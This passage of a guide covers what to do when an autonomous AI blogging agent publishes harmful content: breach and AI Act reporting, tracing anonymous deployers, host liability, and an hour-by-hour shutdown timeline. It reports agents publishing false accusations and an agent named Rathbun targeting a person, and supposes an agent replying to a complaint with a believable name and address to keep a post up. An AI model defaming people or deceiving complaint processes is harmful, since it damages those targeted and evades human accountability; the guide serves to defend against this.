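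| Provider of a high-risk AI system tells the authorities | A serious incident under the AI Act | At most 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The 72-hour limit has no exception for small organisations, and it includes weekends. A controller can report what it knows and add details later. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report. Leah should assume that these rules apply to her, since her blog makes information about members public. Even without a breach, the treasurer can ask her to correct or erase false personal data, and she normally has a month to respond.

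The AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents cover only high-risk systems, so they will rarely affect a blogging agent. A serious incident is a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a garden centre's agent unlawfully rejected job applicants because of their sex, the centre could have to report the incident once the rules for recruitment systems apply in December 2027. If the centre built the system itself, it might also have the provider's duties.

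The EU may relax the rules on data breaches. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that they want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches need reporting, but that no obligation has changed yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that the EU institutions still had to negotiate the proposal.

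### When nobody can find the deployer

A person defamed by an anonymous agent should save the evidence before complaining, because a successful complaint may remove it. They can then report the post to each company that hosts it, citing the rule it breaks, such as a ban on harassment. GitHub's terms allow an automated account only if a human accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for its actions. A complaint to a model provider is less promising, because the deployer may switch between several providers, as Rathbun's did, or run a downloaded model without using a provider at all.

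How much pressure a complaint puts on the host depends on the country:

- In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content. A host that receives a precise, well-founded complaint and does nothing may lose its protection from liability.
- In England, a website operator has a defence against defamation claims over its users' posts. If the complainant can't identify the author, the operator has to follow a set procedure to keep that defence. It normally has 48 hours to forward the complaint, and the author then has five days to reply with a name and postal address. Without a valid reply, the operator has to remove the post. An agent that reads its own mail might answer the complaint, but it would need to supply a believable name and address to keep the post online.
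- In the United States, Section 230 generally protects the host even if it ignores the complaint.

Courts can also help identify the account holder. An English court can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case, which requires a company that has become involved in wrongdoing to disclose what it knows about the wrongdoer. In the United States, the claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech.

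The platform may have only a disposable email address and the IP address from which the agent connected. The IP address might lead to a server company, whose payment records are more likely to contain a real name. Rathbun ran on a virtual private server, which people normally rent, so its deployer may appear in such records. But each company may require a separate application, perhaps in another country, and many delete connection records after a few months. The person harmed should therefore immediately ask them in writing to preserve the records.

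This can cost thousands of pounds, and in England the applicant usually pays the platform's costs as well. The one-year limit for an English defamation claim keeps running in the meantime. The search may end with someone who has no money or a stolen identity. Reliable agent IDs would shorten the search, but few agents have them.

Even if the post stays up, people in the EU and Britain can ask search engines to remove it from the results for their name. Anyone targeted by a post can also publish a reply. Shambaugh thinks his reply worked "for now", but he expects that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

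### The first 24 hours

Suppose Leah opens her blog at 09:00 on Tuesday 1 December and finds the post about the treasurer. The agent wrote the post, which went online at 02:00 and reached 60 subscribers by email. Her check for names missed it because she had not yet added job titles.

| Time | What Leah does |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Saves the page with its address and the time |
| 09:02 | Switches off the upload program and the mail relay from her phone |
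| 09:04 | Hides the post, using her own login |
| 09:08 | Disables every scheduled job, then revokes the model key and the mailbox password |
| 09:15 | Stops all programs under the agent's account, without restarting the server |
| 09:20 | Copies the disk, logs and transcripts, and sends the secretary a hash of the copy |
| 10:00 | Phones the treasurer to explain what happened, who received the post and how to reach her |
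| 10:45 | Lists every place the text went, including GitHub, the emails and any copies on other sites |
| 11:30 | Agrees the wording of the correction with the treasurer |
| 12:00 | Emails the correction to the same 60 people and puts it at the post's address |
| 14:00 | Traces the claim to its source in the log, and looks for other drafts that used it |
| 16:00 | Decides whether the agent also disclosed personal data; if so, the 72 hours end at 09:00 on Friday |
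| 17:00 | Asks search engines to update their copies of the page |
| 09:00, Wednesday | Checks that the agent has done nothing overnight and that the post has not reappeared |

If the treasurer doesn't answer the phone, Leah should still send the correction by noon, without a name. By then the subscribers will have had the accusation for ten hours, and she can send a fuller version later.

The agent stays off on Wednesday unless she has found the cause and tested a fix on a spare copy. If the claim came from a stranger's email, she should rebuild the agent on a new machine with new tokens and restore memory files saved before that email arrived. She keeps the original copy until any dispute with the treasurer is over.
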